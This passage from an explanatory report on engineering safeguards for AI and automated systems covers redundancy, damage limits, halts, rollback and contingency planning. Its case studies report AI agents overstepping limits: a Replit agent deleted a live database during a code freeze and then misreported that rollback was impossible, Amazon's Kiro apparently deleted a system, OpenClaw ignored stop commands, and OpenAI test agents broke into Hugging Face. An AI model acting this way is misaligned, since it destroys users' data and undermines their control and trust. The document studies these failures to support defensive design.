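Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* reports that the FAA required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the 737 MAX could fly again. With two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is right, so it has to stop acting on the data. That is safe only if the pilots can fly without the software's help. Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that use disagreement this way. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs control the slats and flaps, and the system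 disconnects if their outputs differ too much. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. Neither design protects against both programs making the same mistake, just as a second sensor would not help if ice blocked both.

### Can added safeguards cause accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee (interactive complexity) and where events follow one another too quickly for anyone to stop them (tight coupling). An extra safeguard adds parts and interactions, so it can create a new path to failure. It may also encourage people to run the system closer to its limits.

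Perrow's evidence consists mainly of case histories, including Three Mile Island. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor near Detroit melted after a metal plate, which the designers had added as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The Cruise collision also fits Perrow's argument, since the car dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

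In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with few serious accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" included US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. The researchers also found that these organisations trained constantly, reported small mistakes openly, and let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide in an emergency. In their view, redundancy works if an organisation puts continual effort into maintaining it.

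Both sides chose their cases in ways that favoured their conclusions. Perrow started largely from accidents, and there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling that would predict the next one. The Berkeley group started from organisations with good records, which may partly reflect luck when accidents are rare. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, some partly caused by safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. But none of the close calls led to an accidental nuclear war, which the Berkeley group could count in its favour.

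More recent data from nuclear plants suggest that organisations can reduce shared failures. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events in US plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. They do not establish why, and a failed pair of pumps is far less serious than the accidents Perrow had in mind. Still, the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared failures are an unavoidable result of complexity. An organisation can take Perrow's warning seriously and keep redundancy by using a method such as STPA to examine what harm each new safeguard could itself cause.

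### Obtaining and measuring diversity

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers do not rely on chance to make components different. They look for ways in which components could fail together and change the design to remove them. For two safeguards in the hospital, such a search might produce this list:

| What the safeguards share | How they could fail together | How to separate them |
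|---|---|---|
| Data | Neither program has seen a rare type of bleed | Train and test them on scans from different hospitals |
| Method | Both judge the same image in the same way | Base one check on symptoms or another measurement |
| Supplier | Two products contain the same underlying model | Require suppliers to disclose the model |
| Staff | One course leaves all reviewers with the same blind spot | Use separately trained reviewers with separate duties |
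| Power and network | One outage disables both | Give each its own supply and connection |

Systems that appear different may still fail in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The NRC similarly warns that equipment from different manufacturers may have the same design. In 1998, the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had failures in both its motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps because both types used similar packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft.

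Some ways of separating safeguards also help more than others. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, using different models somewhat reduced the overlap in failures, but using different prompts made almost no difference. People can check in a different way, but Anthropic's testers did worst on the dangerous commands that the classifier also missed.

An organisation can measure diversity by testing both safeguards on the same set of known errors. Suppose the hospital inserts 200 wrong reports, of which a checking program misses 20 and a radiologist, working separately, misses 30. If their misses were independent, they would miss about 3 of the same reports (20 × 30 ÷ 200), but they miss 12 of the same reports. By the formula that Nogueira and colleagues use, this is about six standard deviations more than expected, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

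The radiologist thus reduces the program's misses from 20 to 12, when an independent reviewer would have reduced them to 3. She catches 8 of the program's misses, 47% as many as the 17 an independent reviewer would have caught. Part of the overlap may arise because some reports are harder for everyone, but those errors still reach patients. The hospital should examine the 12 reports for a common feature and look for a check that does not depend on it.

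Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. Analysts who estimate the failure rate of such a system should therefore include a shared cause of failure in the calculation, even if testing has not revealed one.

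## Limiting the damage with permissions, automatic halts and rollback

Safeguards can fail together, so an organisation should expect some harmful actions to get past all of them. It can still limit the harm those actions do.

### A simple model of damage

When a system repeats a harmful action, the total damage is roughly a product of three factors:

damage ≈ rate of harmful actions × harm per action × time until they stop

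Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices and, after a faulty update, starts paying some of them twice. It makes 20 duplicate payments a minute, averaging €500 each, and staff stop it after an hour. The company loses 20 × €500 × 60, or €600,000. If the bank accepts only two payments a minute from the agent, the loss falls to €60,000. If software also halts the agent after six minutes, the loss falls to €6,000. And if larger payments need a person's approval, so that the average duplicate is only €50, the loss falls to €600. Each measure cuts the loss tenfold, and together they cut it a thousandfold, but they also slow payments on ordinary days.

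A delay works a little differently. If each payment waits for a set time and staff can cancel it while it waits, the company loses only the payments whose wait has ended:

damage ≈ rate × harm per action × (time until they stop − delay)

A 45-minute delay reduces the company's loss from €600,000 to €150,000, and a delay of more than an hour eliminates it.

The model is least useful when a single action does all the harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database with one command, a rate limit or a quick halt won't prevent the loss. The company has to rely on measures that block the command or make it reversible.

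| Measure | What it reduces | What triggers it | Who can reset it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: access only to what the task needs | Harm per action | Any attempt to go beyond that access | An administrator | The agent inherits a user's wider access |
| Rate limit | Rate | Too many actions in a set period | Nobody, since it resets when the period ends | One harmful action stays within the limit |
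| Spending limit | Total financial damage | Total spending reaches the limit | The budget holder | Costs appear late, or the harm isn't financial |
| Staged release: a few users or machines first | Rate | Each new version | Whoever approves the next stage | The first stages never use the faulty function |
| Delay before irreversible steps | Harm per action | A request to delete, pay or send | Someone with authority to cancel or release the step | Nobody looks during the delay |
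| Separate backup | Harm per action | A schedule makes the copy, and a person starts the restoration | Whoever controls the backup | The agent can delete it too, or it doesn't restore |
| Automatic halt | Time | A measured quantity crosses a threshold | A timer or a named person | The threshold is wrong, or crossing it stops nothing |
| Manual stop | Time | A person's decision | The same person or a superior | Staff hesitate, or the command has no effect |

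In each case, the system being controlled should not be able to change or reset the safeguard. For example, a spending limit does not constrain an agent that can raise it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Finance has the longest record with such limits because its computers have for decades traded faster than people can follow. Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a software error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

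The error was in Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that signaled to this code that an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In July 2012, Knight began installing new code to replace it, which reused the old code's on/off flag. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

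When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the new type of order correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated the old code, which kept sending orders because it could no longer recognise when to stop. From 212 small customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. In terms of the model:

- rate: 4 million trades ÷ 45 minutes, or about 89,000 a minute
- harm per trade: $460 million ÷ 4 million, or $115
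- time: 45 minutes

Knight therefore lost about $10 million a minute on average. The loss did not build up evenly, because Knight's own trades moved prices and the number of faulty servers changed.

Knight had versions of several measures in the table, but they did not limit the damage. It released the new code to a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the trading programme that used the code only started on 1 August, so the staged release could not have revealed the fault before then. Before the market opened that day, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

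The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The tool staff used to monitor positions did not display the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, having added an average of about $2.5 million a second. A halt at $2 million would have stopped the router within a second, with a loss of roughly $140,000 if losses were proportional to positions. The account also collected positions from other sources, so a limit that low might have halted trading on many ordinary days. But even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in less than a minute and a half, with a loss of about $14 million.

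Most of the delay probably came after staff noticed the problem. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the router kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause. As one attempted fix, the team rolled back the new code on the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

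Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under its market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that would exceed a preset financial threshold. The SEC also found that Knight had responded too narrowly to an earlier accident. In October 2011, a trading desk had used leftover test data to quote prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

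### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit did most of its harm in one episode, whereas Knight's router had repeated a small harm millions of times. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an application with the agent when it deleted the application's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

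Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. He had told the agent about the freeze repeatedly, including eleven times in capital letters. The agent still had permission to change the database throughout the freeze, so these warnings, like written instructions to Claude Code, could at most make a deletion less likely. SaaStr writes that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze. An enforceable freeze would have removed the agent's permission to write to the database until a person restored it.

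The most important missing limit was a separate database for development. The agent worked directly on the live database, and Lemkin had not realised that it was also the development database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Within days, Replit began to separate development and live databases automatically. It also announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent while preventing it from changing anything. SaaStr welcomed this mode but did not consider it a true code freeze.

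According to Fortune, the agent's later explanation was that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. A language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of why it acted, and Replit's changes do not depend on it. With separate databases, a similar command from the agent could delete only test data.

According to Replit's current documentation, a published application normally gets its own production database automatically, but users with some older databases still have to turn on this protection themselves.

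### Amazon's explanation of its outage

In December 2025, a tool for viewing cloud costs became unavailable in one of the 39 regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to "delete and recreate" a system. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review their changes.

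Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the event brief and extremely limited, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS was entirely false. Amazon's statement does not give a duration or describe what Kiro did, so the 13-hour figure and the account of the decision to delete come only from the Financial Times' sources.

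The same limit was missing in both accounts. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon's comments in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. An agent that works with an engineer's permissions can do anything the engineer can. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but the access is riskier to give to an agent if the agent is more likely than an experienced engineer to try to fix a fault by deleting a live system. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving the agent its own, narrower role.

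Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Requests for access are much rarer than individual commands, so approval fatigue should be less of a problem.

### Backups and rollback

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It reduces the harm of an action that has already happened, but only in the parts of the system it covers. It can restore a deleted record, but it can't recall an email or make a leaked secret private again.

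In Lemkin's case, the agent said rollback was impossible and it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying it worked. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and its false answer nearly prevented the recovery. After a failure, staff should check the backup itself instead of asking the system that failed. They should also practise restoring backups beforehand, because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete.

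Users can also misjudge what a rollback restores. At the time of the incident, Replit's documentation said that a rollback included database changes, according to The Stack. Replit now says that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and that users have to restore a production database separately. Separating the two makes sense, because undoing a week of programming should not erase a week of customers' orders. But someone who remembers the old behaviour might think they have restored data when they have restored only code.

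Restoring data can do harm because it replaces everything that has changed since the backup. Replit makes users type "restore" before it switches the database to a backup. Replit keeps the replaced data, but only its support staff can bring it back. At Knight, the team restored an earlier version of the software without confirming that it was safe, which spread the fault from one server to eight. It is safer to stop the system, restore one server or a copy, and check the result before restoring the rest.

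### Stock-exchange circuit breakers

A stock-exchange circuit breaker automatically halts trading across a whole market. US exchanges introduced theirs in 1988, after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, software compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, with its value at the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
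|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Nobody has to decide whether to stop trading, and it resumes through auctions when the halt ends. This avoids the hesitation that was costly at Knight, but makes the choice of threshold more important.

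The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges have changed the thresholds several times. The original rule stopped trading after a fall of 250 points in the Dow, which was then about 12%. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points came to represent a much smaller percentage fall. In October 1997, when the threshold was 350 points, trading stopped after a fall of only 4.54%. The index had fallen at least that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. A second halt closed the market early the same afternoon. The exchanges then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. In May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the first threshold to 7% in 2012.

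Limits on AI systems can become outdated in the same way. If a company halts an agent after 1,000 transactions an hour, ordinary business growth will eventually trigger the halt. A threshold set relative to normal activity adapts to growth, but a slowly worsening fault can also raise it.

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the 7% threshold triggered trading halts on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, the third of them one second after the market opened. Each time, all of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading as intended, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The CME, a futures exchange, was not connected to the automatic signal, so its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime. Options exchanges cancelled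 about 5,000 trades that had reached the reporting system after the halts began, a rollback of sorts.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members represented exchanges and large trading firms, which had a stake in the system they were judging, and nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that buying recovered, especially for shares that had fallen heavily.

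### Do thresholds attract the price?

A trader who expects a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough traders do this, they push the price towards the threshold and make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, investors become less willing to hold shares as a halt approaches, because they cannot react to news during the halt. Prices must fall further to attract buyers, which brings the market closer to the threshold that triggers a halt. The researchers then examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. According to MIT Sloan, as the market approached the threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. These findings agree with the model, but they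 do not establish how much the circuit breaker contributed, because markets also tend to become more volatile in a steep fall for other reasons.

Other studies found the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, reported in a summary that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed as prices approached the level that would trigger an interruption. The MWCB Working Group also rejected a magnet effect at 7% and 13%, noting that prices kept falling after the 7% halts but never reached 13%. That is a weak test, because the magnet effect concerns how traders behave just before a threshold, and where prices settle afterwards reveals little about it.

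The clearest failure was in China, where a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold took effect in January 2016. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. Chinese share prices normally vary more than American ones, so a 5% fall was less exceptional there. Overall, the evidence suggests that a threshold too close to normal variation does harm, but it doesn't settle whether a magnet effect occurs at the US thresholds.

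Chen, the lead author, would prefer regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. Engineers can apply the same idea to other automatic halts. Knight's trading volume was an indirect sign of trouble, since volume also rises on busy days. Comparing the router's output with its input would have been a more specific check, because normal trading could not produce an average of nearly 19,000 trades for each small customer order.

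A magnet effect can occur only when people know the threshold and gain by acting before it is reached. This could happen with an agent's users if a service warned them that it was about to suspend the agent. They might rush to submit their remaining tasks, which would increase the load just when the operator wanted to reduce it.

### The cost of stopping

Halting a service can harm the people who depend on it. The December incident at AWS affected one tool for viewing costs, so keeping it switched off did little harm. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage had disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in automation software. Customers would face similar disruption if an operator halted such a central system because of a false alarm.

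An organisation can compare the costs of false triggers with the expected benefit of an automatic halt in advance. Suppose a halt would prevent a loss of €5 million about once in ten years, a benefit of €500,000 a year. If each false trigger costs €20,000, the halt is worthwhile if there are fewer than 25 a year. This assumes that staff leave the halt switched on. After enough false triggers, they may raise its threshold or disable the halt, as pilots might have done with a ground-collision system that interfered too often.

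When a complete stop would be very disruptive, a partial one may be enough. An operator can block an agent's changes while customers continue to use the existing service, as a properly enforced code freeze does, or stop the agent in only one region or customer account. At Knight, disconnecting the faulty router would have interrupted about 1% of trading in listed US shares. That would have inconvenienced customers, but very probably cost Knight less than the $10 million a minute it was losing. The default should therefore be whichever option does less harm if the alarm is wrong or the diagnosis takes an hour, and the contingency plan should specify it in advance.

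A manual stop also has to reach the system by a route that still works after the failure. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest messages to delete and wait for her approval, but its memory system dropped the instruction and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she terminated the agent's process.

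Her commands were messages to the agent, so they depended on the same software that had already lost her first instruction. Terminating the process worked because the operating system carried it out without relying on the agent. Removing the agent's access to the mailbox would also have worked, even if the agent had been running on a machine she could not reach. Knight's monitoring tool had a related weakness, because the high volume of trades that staff needed to see also made its reports late and inaccurate. A stop control and the monitoring that informs it should therefore use equipment and credentials separate from those of the system they control, and staff should test them while that system is under heavy load.

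## Contingency plans and emergency response

A contingency plan is a prepared and rehearsed set of actions for a failure that prevention did not stop. After someone stops a harmful system, people still have to do the work it was doing, so the plan sets out who will do that work and how. It also settles decisions that staff would otherwise have to make under pressure and with poor information.

### What a usable plan contains

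*AI incident response plans*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists questions that a company's employees should be able to answer if something went wrong today. The questions include what counts as an incident, whom to notify and when, whether anyone has practised the procedure, and who can make the "no-go" decision to stop operations. A plan that answers them needs at least six parts.

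A contingency plan first needs a trigger, a condition that starts it. A specific threshold, such as "more than 5% of outputs fail an automatic check within ten minutes", avoids arguments about what counts as "serious problems with the system". To set that threshold, an organisation needs to know how the system normally behaves, which is why IAPP recommends recording a baseline.

The plan also needs a named person and a deputy on each shift, either of whom can suspend the service without asking anyone. Knight Capital's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect their order router, and Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests for help surged.

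A contingency plan also needs a substitute for the system, such as manual work or a simpler program, and two recovery targets. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable interruption. The recovery point objective is the largest acceptable loss of data, measured in time. If a company copies its records every 15 minutes and can restore them within two hours, a failure just before the next copy loses almost 15 minutes of records and up to two hours of service. More frequent copies reduce the loss of records and spare equipment shortens the interruption, so the company has to pay for each separately. The recovery time objective also has to be shorter than the time the substitute can stand in for the system.

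The fifth part is a list of outside contacts, such as the supplier, the regulator and the emergency services, kept where staff can reach it during the failure. Someone should call the numbers from time to time to check that they work. San Francisco's dispatchers had a number for Waymo during the blackout, but one of their calls lasted 53 minutes.

Finally, the plan needs conditions for restarting the system. IAPP recommends testing the repaired system, particularly for the harm that occurred, documenting those tests, and comparing its performance with earlier results before it returns to normal use. Writing these conditions before an incident helps because people will be under pressure to restore the system during one.

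### A hospital that loses its triage tool

Suppose the CT program that moves suspected bleeds to the front of the radiologists' queue fails on a busy winter evening. In this example, with invented figures, 24 scans arrive each hour between 5 and 10 p.m., two of which show a bleed. The three radiologists on duty each take ten minutes to read a scan, so together they read 18 an hour.

The queue therefore grows by six scans an hour even when the program works. By 10 p.m., 30 scans are waiting, and the radiologists clear them overnight. The hospital accepts this because a radiologist usually sees a flagged scan within ten minutes, and most patients who wait have nothing urgent.

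Without the program, the radiologists read scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed waits as long as everyone else:

waiting time = scans in the queue ÷ scans read per hour

The hospital has decided that nobody should wait more than an hour, which means no more than 18 scans in the queue. If the program fails at 5 p.m. with an empty queue, the staff have three hours before they reach that limit, but if it fails at 8 p.m., 18 scans are already waiting and they have no time. The staff should therefore call in help based on the length of the queue, regardless of the time since the failure.

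A fourth radiologist would stop the queue from growing, and a fifth would shorten it by six scans an hour. If a radiologist on call needs 45 minutes to log in from home, the queue will grow by four or five scans in the meantime, so the hospital should call when 13 are waiting.

Sorting by hand is quicker to arrange. If a radiographer, the technician who takes the scans, looks at each new one for 90 seconds and moves obvious bleeds up the queue, this takes 36 minutes of every hour, which one person can manage. If the radiographer recognises 80% of bleeds and ten patients with bleeds arrive during the five hours, two of them would wait in the ordinary queue. If the program recognises 95%, one such patient would wait there every second evening when it is working.

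The plan might fit on one page:

| Part of the plan | The hospital's decision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The program returns no ranking for five minutes, or misses a known bleed in its hourly test |
| Authority | The senior radiologist on the shift switches the program off, or the deputy if the senior is busy |
| Substitute | A radiographer starts sorting by hand within ten minutes |
| Extra staff | The shift leader calls two radiologists when 13 scans are waiting |
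| Recovery time | The program is back before the next evening's peak |
| Data loss | No scans, and at most five minutes of rankings |
| Outside contacts | The supplier, the ambulance service and a neighbouring hospital |
| Restart | The program passes a set of test scans, then runs for one night without affecting the queue |

If nobody on call answers, the hospital has to reduce arrivals. With three radiologists reading 18 scans an hour, it would need to send a quarter of its patients elsewhere. The neighbouring hospital may not have capacity for them if it uses the same product and the supplier's servers have failed. The planner should ask the neighbour about this beforehand, because otherwise each hospital may name the other as its fallback for the same outage.

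The calculation so far assumes that radiologists read as quickly without the program as with it. Suppose they are used to seeing its result before they open a scan, and now need 12 minutes per scan without it. Three radiologists then read 15 scans an hour, and the queue grows by nine an hour. The wait reaches an hour after 1 hour 40 minutes instead of three hours, and the hospital needs five radiologists to keep up instead of four.

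### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose practice as automation improved. A staff's ability to work manually therefore declines unless somebody maintains it. Turnover alone reduces it. If a tenth of a hospital's radiologists leave each year, regardless of experience, and their replacements have only worked with the AI program, the share who have worked without it falls to 59% after five years (0.9⁵) and 35% after ten.

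It is harder to establish whether experienced people lose skill. In her review of research on diagnostic AI, Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). Zhou (2025) describes its design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then performed some examinations with the software and some without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without the software in the three months after.

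The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. It fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the difference 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas were as frequent as before, and the doctors found eight cancers after the introduction and six before it.

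Critics have offered several explanations other than lost skill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubts that someone with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London notes that the endoscopy department went through major changes midway through the study.

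Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The share of patients who were women also fell, from 62% before the introduction to 55% after. This change cannot explain the decline in the detection rate, because doctors find more adenomas in men, so it should have raised the rate. But other, unrecorded differences might explain the decline.

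A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured skill as the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

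| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors while they used the AI was statistically significant. Between the first phase and the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, about what chance would produce. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the last phase than in the first, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, so the trial does not rule out a modest loss. In the Polish study, the odds were 31% lower after adjustment, with an interval from 11% to 47% lower, so the two intervals overlap.

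The studies also differ in whether doctors kept using AI, which matters for contingency planning. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether by the last phase and had time to readjust, while the Polish doctors still used it on some days and worked without it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.

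A temporary loss would still be a problem in an outage. Staff would have been using the triage tool until it failed, so their situation is closer to the Polish study than to the Norwegian trial. An eye-tracking study that both groups cite found that doctors moved their eyes less when AI assisted them. If those doctors had begun to wait for the software's markings, they might keep doing so in the first hours without it.

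### Practising without the AI

The Polish study prompted letters to the journal, and its authors replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis for trials to test. In one letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who hand part of a task to a reliable tool practise that part less and direct their attention elsewhere. They do not consider this harmful in itself, but say it becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills it will need if the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling "AI-off" practice in routine work or simulation.

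Such practice may lead doctors to miss more adenomas. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If those figures apply and a doctor does one examination in ten without AI, they will miss adenomas in about 0.8 more patients per 100. But the benefit of AI is uncertain, since a trial at Zhou's hospital and several observational studies found no improvement. In their reply to the letters, the Polish authors suggest that doctors in the comparison groups of randomised trials may have performed worse than usual because they used AI on other patients, which could explain the disagreement. Zhou considers this hard to judge without examining each trial's design.

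Simulation avoids putting patients at risk. A radiologist could sort last month's scans without the AI program, then compare the result with the patients' eventual diagnoses. This would give the radiologist practice in judging scans but would not test the whole procedure, because nobody would have to find the paper forms or reach the radiologist on call.

Pilots have faced the problem of losing skills to automation for longer than doctors. Research cited in the Polish authors' reply found that heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* draws on aviation to argue that people who work with AI need regular practice without it, and that institutions should require this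 practice instead of leaving it to individuals. It gives examples, such as a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and becomes less able to notice what is missing from them, but it does not measure how quickly that happens.

Aviation also has advantages that most workplaces lack. Pilots can practise emergencies in a simulator, and on a clear day they can fly by hand with a colleague beside them and the autopilot ready to take over. A benefits office that stopped using its AI system for an afternoon would build up a backlog. But it could still process a few cases by hand each week to find problems, such as old forms that no longer match the database.

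Professional bodies have started to write down such requirements. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors maintain competence as well as how they acquire it. But Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, warn that such guidance rests on little evidence. Nobody has established how much practice without AI doctors need to stay competent.

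### Guidance for critical infrastructure

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, for instance in a power station or a wastewater plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most detailed government guidance on what operators of this technology should do when AI fails. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it in December 2025 with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

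The agencies tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance. Operators should also add the new ways the AI can fail to their existing safety procedures and incident plans, along with steps for bypassing or replacing it. They first need an inventory of their AI components and everything that depends on them, so that they don't overlook a component that needs a substitute.

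Several recommendations concern the contract with the supplier. Operators should ask whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection. They should also keep control over when its AI features are on, because if only the supplier can switch off a feature, the plant's emergency plan depends on reaching the supplier. The contract should require the supplier to tell operators if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice.

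The agencies distinguish between AI that advises and AI that directly influences a process, where a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Their example of advisory AI is a system that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. If the system stopped working, the operator could return to a fixed maintenance schedule with little loss for days. If an AI system that adjusts a valve failed, the substitute might have to take over within seconds, so it would have to be conventional automation. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

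CISA and its partners also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also expect human review of the AI's decisions to help keep staff in practice, but this is doubtful if the World Economic Forum article is right, because approving a recommendation to close a valve exercises different skills from deciding that the valve needs closing. An operator could check this at its own plant by having staff run part of the process without AI, under supervision, and recording how well they do.

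The principles are voluntary. Operators choose their own thresholds, so two plants could both follow the guidance while one switches to manual control far later than the other.

### OpenAI's response in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline detailed enough to measure how long each stage of the response took.

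| Date | Event |
|---|---|
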